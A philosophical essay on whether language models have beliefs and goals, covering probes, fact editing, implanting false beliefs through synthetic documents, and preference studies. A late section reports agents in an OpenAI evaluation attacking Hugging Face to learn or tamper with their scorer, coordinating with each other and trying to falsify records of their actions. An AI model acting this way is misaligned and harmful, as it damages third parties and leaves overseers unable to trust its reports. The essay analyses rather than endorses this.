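To find a state that marks truth, researchers usually train a *probe*, a simple classifier that receives a model's activations but not the sentence that produced them. They run many true and false statements through the model, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that this number is high for the truths and low for the falsehoods:

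Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights 1 and −1, and *b* is 0. The sum is 2, and the probe gives an 88% probability that the statement is true. If an experimenter lowers the first activation from 3 to −1, the sum becomes −2 and the probability falls to 12%.

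Changing the combination of activations that a probe reads necessarily changes the probe's output, but it may not change the language model's answer, because the model's later layers may not use that combination. So a probe can read information that the model never uses, just as some of the brain regions that encode a mouse's expectation may hold unused copies of it.

A probe may also be detecting something other than truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did well on lists of simple facts, but their lists contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The truths on any list of settled facts have other things in common. Most are easy to check online, for instance, and most Westerners believe them. A probe trained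 on the list could pick up any of these properties.

### A board game and the Eiffel Tower

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. Using probes, they could tell from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when the experimenters altered the activations for a square such as e4 from black to white, the network's next moves suited a board with a white piece there better than one with a black piece.

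This was an early success for the kind of counterfactual that use requires. It also fits one part of propositional modularity, the claim that each belief can have effects of its own. The legal moves depend on the whole board, so the network would have been unlikely to choose suitable moves if changing one square had scrambled all the others. But a board has only 64 squares, each in one of three states, and the belief that a café is open bears on far more than a black piece on e4 does.

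Researchers soon tried to change ordinary facts in language models. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of one model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its output also included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But according to Chalmers, the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted to complete "Rome has a tower called". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could presumably complete that sentence as well as give the travel advice.

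Meng's team had chosen where to edit by a method called *causal tracing*, which works roughly like this:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
2. Add random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" recovers, those layers seem to carry the fact.

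*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J had got right. At the layer people usually edited, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

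The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because an edit at one layer may override information that comes from another, just as someone can change a letter at any sorting office it passes through. So changing a fact at a layer doesn't show that the model stored it there. The result counts against the view that each belief has its own location, but propositional modularity doesn't require separate locations, as Egan argued about distributed representations.

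The lesson also applies to brains, because it concerns what such experiments can prove. Ramirez and colleagues made mice afraid of a box by reactivating cells in the dentate gyrus, which shows that those cells can affect the fear, but not that the memory of the box was only in those cells.

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

A more thorough way to change a belief is to retrain the model on documents that take it for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a direct edit to the weights and a persuasive instruction in the prompt, chosen as the best of 20.

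One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the claim carried over to related questions, the researchers set tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery, and roughly estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They used another language model to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and left out ambiguous answers.

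The retrained and prompted models usually applied the false claims, even several steps away from the original topic, but the directly edited models mostly did not. The variety of the documents also mattered. When the researchers kept the number at 40,000 but made all the documents paraphrases of a single text, the model still did about as well on direct questions but applied the claim much less often elsewhere. A test that asks only direct questions therefore would not show whether a model that repeats a claim also applies it.

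They then challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false claims, but the retrained ones mostly kept all but the most absurd ones. Making a retrained model reason for longer had a negligible effect.

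The table shows the four kinds of claim. The last column comes from a stricter probe, which the researchers trained on a smaller model specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of claim | Example | After retraining, did it survive challenge? | Could the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | mostly | no |
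| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | mostly | in two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | mostly | yes |
| Plain falsehood | gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not | yes |

The gravity model is the most instructive failure. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Anyone predicting its answers would have to know which kind of question was coming. We might say that it half believed the law, or that it had two states that each partly counted as a belief. Either way, "it believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law" supports fewer counterfactuals than it seems to.

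A simpler probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the prompted models' implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, much as it did for the retrained models. This was misleading, because the prompted models often abandoned the same claims in an argument. But the stricter probe's success doesn't show that the retrained models disbelieved what they said. Slocum and colleagues suspect it partly detected traces of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

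These experiments also bear on the dedicated actor. When the researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise its own reasoning. The retrained models did much better under scrutiny, so they don't seem to have been pretending in the same way. This is decent evidence, though an actor who never broke character would also do well under scrutiny.

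### Believing whatever is in the prompt

Retraining a model for every new claim is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B, on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document. They then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on.

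An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model did worse when a user pushed back, and it also did worse than models retrained on a single claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". In the original model, these terms appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones.

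To improve the results, the researchers also rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt, even in its written reasoning. They warn that this makes their main measure harder to trust, because they trained the model on something very close to it. By "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true.

If this is belief, it is an unusual kind, because it lasts only as long as the conversation. The weights are the same whichever claim is in the prompt, so none of them can be the stored belief that cakes bake at 450°F. They only make the model ready to treat the claim as known. This fits Egan's suggestion that a belief in use depends on current activations better than it fits the idea that every belief is a lasting item in memory.

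### Harry Potter becomes more likely to be real

If beliefs are separate, researchers should be able to add one without disturbing unrelated ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that the usual method of retraining often fails this test. They trained models on documents describing an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. The documents mentioned invented companies and people as if they were real. They then asked the models about names unrelated to the documents and measured how likely the models were to continue "It is" with "real" rather than "fictional".

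Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before training and a 55% chance afterwards. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the figure rose from 3% to 53%. Nutter and colleagues call this *reality drift*.

Some spillover is compatible with belief, because folk psychology allows for ordinary holism. A person who learned that a dozen unlikely-sounding companies existed might reasonably become less confident that the next one was made up. But no reasonable person would start to wonder whether Harry Potter was real. In this respect, the model looks more like Network A, in which facts share connections.

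The damage also depends on how researchers make the change. Nutter and colleagues also trained an earlier version of the model, which only predicted text, on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. The new claims took hold about as firmly, but Harry Potter rose only to 25%. In a separate test with five false claims, this method avoided 73% of the drift on invented names, though it implanted the claims slightly less strongly. So shared weights create a risk of interference but don't fix its amount, and 25% for Harry Potter is still a good deal.

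The researchers compared how credible the retrained model found real and invented things, both by asking it directly and by using a probe. The gap had narrowed on both measures, but in the model's answers this was mostly because invented things had become more credible, while in the probe's results it was mostly because real things had become less credible. Anyone who wants to say what the model now believes about a particular invented company has to decide which measure to trust.

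### Writing down everything a system believes

The experiments so far each tested propositions chosen in advance. David Chalmers wants something more ambitious, *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining what an AI system does by its attitudes to propositions, as worked out from its internal mechanisms. He says researchers need to identify whole propositions, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to identify the system's attitude to a proposition, because the system might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

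Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is *thought logging*, building a tool that lists a system's important attitudes as they occur. The log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from a complete physical description of him. Nobody has such a description of a person, but Chalmers notes that engineers have something close to one for a neural network.

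They lack a rule for getting from the description to the beliefs. Theories of content mostly appeal to *information* (what a state correlates with), which probes rely on, or to *use* (what the state affects), which interventions rely on. Chalmers expects a good theory to need both. Existing tools are also far from producing an open-ended log. In one of the better attempts, researchers trained separate probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another to match them, so that they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method finds only the kinds of proposition its designers built it to find.

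Chalmers accepts that the ordinary concepts of belief and desire may prove too crude, and that researchers may have to design better ones. An eliminativist could therefore join his programme in good faith while expecting the finished log to contain no beliefs.

### Belief or acceptance?

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think that searching for beliefs inside a model can't succeed without careful study of what the model does. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is honest without believing it, and she might stop accepting it when he asks her for a loan. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake.

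A state of acceptance could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require, since it could affect a model's answers, be fairly coherent and turn up across many subjects. To tell acceptance from belief, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. They could ask the model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F for advice on a cake for a family tea, and then on 10,000 cakes for a bakery that will go bankrupt if it burns them. If the model switched to 350°F only for the bakery, it probably accepted the higher figure without believing it.

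Friedman and Duede compare this with a dispute in neuroscience. Researchers had studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after others watched the fish hunting. When they applied signals of that kind, they discovered a filtering mechanism. They could not have learned which signals to try from recordings alone.

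This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, and the prompted models that passed a probe and then gave way in an argument illustrate the danger. It is a weaker objection to interventions, which already look for a change in behaviour. Friedman and Duede also suggest that scientists can answer many pressing questions about language models from behaviour alone, without settling whether the models have beliefs. That may work for deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice, but it can't help with Ruth and Sally.

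### Clouseau's beliefs, and the woman's

None of these experiments gave a model two beliefs that were each enough for the same conclusion, the case Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought a network could not handle. Language models would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could teach one that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, ask whether the butler is lying, and record the activations. They could then ask the question again, suppressing whatever carries the information about the train while copying in the recorded activations for the hotel. This would keep the hotel belief exactly as active or idle as it was the first time, as the careful counterfactual about Clouseau required.

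The experiment would work only if researchers could identify activations that carry one fact and not the other. If they could, and suppressing the fact about the train changed the model's answer while suppressing the fact about the hotel did not, the model would have relied on one of two stored beliefs even though the same weights store all its knowledge. If every way of suppressing one fact also disturbed the other, the argument from Network A would look much stronger.

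Even a clear success would not show that people have beliefs. Brains differ from language models in most respects, and the models learned from text that people wrote. Tracking what the writers treat as true would help a system predict their text, even if the writers had no beliefs. But eliminativists who argue from connectionism need the general claim that a system with shared storage can't have separate beliefs. One clear counterexample would refute that claim, so they could no longer use it to argue that brains lack separate beliefs.

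Another reason for caution is that people can acquire a stable belief from a single piece of evidence. The woman needs one phone call to learn that the café is shut, whereas implanting a claim in a model usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A sentence in the prompt works as quickly as the phone call, but the model may drop the claim as soon as someone argues against it. If a stranger told the woman to reconsider from first principles whether the café was shut, she would probably still believe that it was.

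## When does an artificial agent have a goal?

People ascribe desires to machines at least as readily as beliefs. They say that a chess program wants to win or that a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) is a thought experiment about how ascribing desires to machines can go wrong.

### Shooting at a hologram

Alexander imagines a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with its camera, and fires a laser at any area that looks blue enough. Anyone who watched it would probably say that it wanted to rid the world of blue things.

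He then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot could get rid of the blue by destroying the projector, but it fires through the hologram every time it enters the room. If someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it doesn't resist, and it starts shooting at yellow things.

The robot might also contain a module with human-level intelligence that can watch the robot's actions but can't change its program. Even if the module learned exactly how holograms work, the robot would keep firing at them. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". (An outcome's *utility* is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it.) If anyone had the goal of destroying blue things, it was the people who built the robot, perhaps to fight terrorists in blue uniforms.

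Alexander compares giving the robot a narrower goal, to shoot at whatever its camera registers as blue, to overfitting a curve. He seems right, because although this goal fits what the robot does with both the hologram and the lens, it only restates the program. It doesn't help us predict anything new if, say, the laser breaks. A robot that really wanted to destroy blue things might then ram them, or go and get the laser repaired.

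To say that a system has a goal is therefore partly to say what it would do if its usual means stopped working. In the rooms the robot was built for, "it wants less blue in the world" and "it fires at blue" predict the same behaviour. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Rohin Shah raises this problem for AI systems in general, asking why a goal that predicts all of a system's observed behaviour should also predict its behaviour in new circumstances.

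### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

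A mouse that keeps choosing right may want the cheese, or it may just like the right-hand square or have a habit of turning right. To find out which, we can change the cheese or the ice and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. The table shows what each kind of mouse should then choose.

| Change | Wants the cheese | Wants to be in the right-hand square | Always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
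| None | right | right | right |
| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | left | right | right |
| Mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time | left | left | right |
| Both | right | left | right |

Kenton and colleagues also distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. They cut off a variable's further effects and check whether the agent still adapts to changes in that variable. Suppose the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to adjust to a change in the ice, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square still does.

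By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error with rewards) the same way. After training, the policy is frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent even if the finished policy isn't. The same applies to Alexander's robot, because its builders would have written a different program if they had expected holograms.

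This verdict is less clearly right for a language model. Kenton and colleagues point out that we can tell a person that her actions now have different effects. We can tell a language model too, and it may then act differently even though its weights stay the same. A chatbot that looks for another source after learning that a website is down is more like the person than the thermostat in this respect.

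The definition can also help settle whether a system is trying to influence people. Suppose engineers train a recommender system to show people whatever a model of the user predicts they will click on. Earlier researchers had argued that such a system has no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how engineers built the user model. If they built it from records of past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and so change what the system learns to recommend. By their test, the system would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

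All these tests work only if the agent knows about the change. If the cheese moves and the mouse still turns right, it may not want cheese, or it may not have noticed the move. So we can't test what a system wants without assuming something about what it believes.

### A scientist who has never heard of goals

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, ask when explaining behaviour requires both beliefs and goals. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physics but has no notion of wanting or believing anything. She studies an unfamiliar one-centimetre blob on a floor below two chutes ten centimetres apart. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one chute within five seconds. In over 90% of the trials, the blob is directly under that chute by then.

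The scientist knows nothing about how the blob works, but she can still predict where it will be after three seconds. Suppose it never moves faster than two centimetres per second (an invented figure). After three seconds, it must be within four centimetres of the correct chute to arrive in time. A line halfway between the chutes is five centimetres from each, so the blob must already be on the correct side of it. McGregor and Chrisley call this reasoning *teleological* because she uses where the blob will end up to work out what it will do on the way.

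Reasoning of this kind is not enough to show that something has a goal. A marble released in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and we can use that to work out roughly where it was a moment earlier, but nobody thinks the marble wants to reach the bottom.

McGregor and Chrisley add something like belief once the scientist also knows what can affect the system. A well-known test from developmental psychology illustrates their argument. Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to another box. When Sally returns, she should go to the first box, because no information about the move has reached her. Going there won't get her the marble, but it would have if Anne had left it alone. To predict what Sally will do, the scientist has to consider a world in which Anne didn't move the marble and ask what would get Sally the marble in that world. That world plays the part of Sally's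 belief, and getting the marble plays the part of her goal.

If this is right, beliefs and goals are more than an inherited habit of thought, because someone without the habit would have reason to invent something similar. An eliminativist can still call them a useful device for prediction. There is also a risk of applying the device too freely. We could say that Alexander's robot does want to rid the world of blue things, but falsely believes that the hologram is a solid object. If we attribute enough false beliefs to an agent, we can reconcile any goal with any failure. In the robot's case, the fact that no information about holograms ever changes where it fires counts against this explanation.

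### A pet parrot or property rights

Language models also state preferences about matters unrelated to a user's request. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether these preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, including "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

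To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that a model's utility for an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average *μ*(*x*), with variance *σ*²(*x*). The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and tested how well they predicted others. The fit improved as models got larger.

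Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The researchers conclude that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense. They call some of these values shocking, including cases where a model valued itself above humans.

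The result is good evidence that the large models' answers are not random, but much weaker evidence that the models want anything. A program that always picked the longer description would also avoid cycles (ties aside), but we would not say that it wanted the outcomes described. Avoiding cycles shows that something ranks the options, but not what it ranks them by or whether the model would act to bring about the higher-ranked outcome. The experiment relied mainly on stated preferences, and Pal and colleagues found that GPT-4o often bet against its own forecasts, which is a reason not to assume that a model acts on what it states.

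Some of the stability may also come from averaging. Because the experimenters present each pair of options in both orders, a model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent between them. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to remove a bias towards one position, and people's preferences also depend on how someone frames a question. But a steady average can hide individual choices that flip when the options change places, so a critic could say that the model has no definite preference on any one occasion.

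Mazeika and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from an intervention. They altered a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. The change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios, so it probably affected something more general than a list of answers. To test for a goal, researchers would have to go further. They could give the model a task in which it can bring about an outcome its answers favor, block the obvious way of doing so, and see whether it tries another.

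### The answers or the scorer?

Something similar happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents (language models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research later read the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the program that scored their work, not to steal the answers.

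Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the answers anyway. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got an answer and reject it if they had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers. Their behaviour makes much more sense in a world where the check exists, just as Sally's makes sense in a world where the marble hasn't moved.

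Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others said they wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure they could share. Stated reasons are only moderately good evidence of actual ones, as Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers showed. METR also saw activity fall when the agents found nothing useful about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended at about the same time.

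Several counterfactuals would separate the two motives.

- Suppose the agents had read a reliable description of the scorer before the attack. If they were after the scorer, they would have had little reason to go ahead. If they were after the answers, they would have had as much reason as before.
- Suppose they had known that Hugging Face held the answers but nothing about the scorer. Then only agents who were after the answers should have attacked.
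- Suppose they had known that it held details of the scorer but no answers. Then only agents who were after the scorer should have attacked.

A fourth case actually occurred. Agents could already produce the answers, and they attacked anyway. This is probably the best evidence for METR's view.

Both motives could be means to a passing score. One could test this with Kenton and colleagues' method by telling the agents that nobody would use their scores. If they still tried to understand the scorer, they would seem to have some other reason for doing so. It is also unclear whether each agent wanted only its own task to pass. Some ran experiments that would give the others information but were likely to ruin their own chances. These agents often had little to lose, because the others recruited those that were nearly out of budget or expected to be disqualified anyway. It would be stronger evidence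 of self-sacrifice if an agent with a good chance of passing also volunteered.

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run such tests on the main model involved. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. Still, unlike the blue-minimizing robot, these agents tried quite different ways of getting a passing score when one failed, and they changed their plans when they learned something new. This behavior would be hard to predict without ascribing some goal to them, even if we can't be sure which.

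### Fooling a program

Many of the agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. This may not be deception in the usual sense, which is an attempt to make someone believe something false. A man who puts a metal disc into a vending machine is cheating the owner, but he isn't obviously deceiving the machine, which has no beliefs about coins. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying records always named the automated scorer as the target, never people. Greenblatt likewise reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

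The two motives support different predictions, though the difference may not matter to someone who has to rely on the records, since a false record can mislead her either way. If the agents had learned that only people would read the records, those that wanted to fool the scorer should have stopped falsifying them, while those that wanted to hide something from people should have continued. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, where their plans were easy to read. This is some evidence that they weren't trying to hide from people, though METR isn't sure why they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read the reasoning.

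### Planning a party in Smallville

If artificial agents have desires, it may also matter morally whether they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that things may already go well or badly for some AI systems. One version of their argument starts from *desire satisfactionism*, the theory that someone's life goes better to the extent that her desires are satisfied. On this theory, any AI systems that have desires also have wellbeing.

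Their main candidates are *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that store observations, plans and goals as ordinary sentences. Researchers built a group of these agents for a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its plans.

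On a common account of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Robert Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to qualify, and its goal is unusually easy to test because it is a sentence in a file. An experimenter could delete that sentence, leave everything else alone, and run the same day again. If the invitations stopped, she would know from this change to the system's internal state that the sentence had made a difference. This arrangement is close to how Fodor pictured desire, except that the sentence is in English and stored outside the neural network.

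The experiment would not show whose desire it was. The same language model would presumably plan a funeral if the file contained instructions to do so. So the desire may belong to the system of model and files rather than to the model alone.

A more basic objection is that wanting something requires feeling. On the *hedonic theory* of desire, an agent wants something only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to get that thing, so a system without conscious experience has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that someone could act purely from duty, and want to, without feeling any pleasure. This reply seems fair as a point about desire, but it doesn't show that satisfying an unfelt desire is good for anyone.

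Stalnaker's account may also be too permissive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that, on this account, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goals. A frozen policy can respond to what it observes without adapting when the effects of its actions change, so it might count as having desires without being an agent by Kenton and colleagues' standard. Many people would find it hard to believe that such a program could be badly off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that our uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing should change how we treat the systems we build, but they don't claim to have proved that any system has it.

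Whether the party planner has a desire depends partly on what it would do if its plans went wrong. Suppose it learned that the building it had chosen was closed. If it kept inviting people there, it would look more like the robot firing at the hologram, and it might have no desire to satisfy. If it found another building and told its guests, it would be much harder to deny that it wanted to hold the party. A critic would then do better to argue that getting what it wants isn't good for it.
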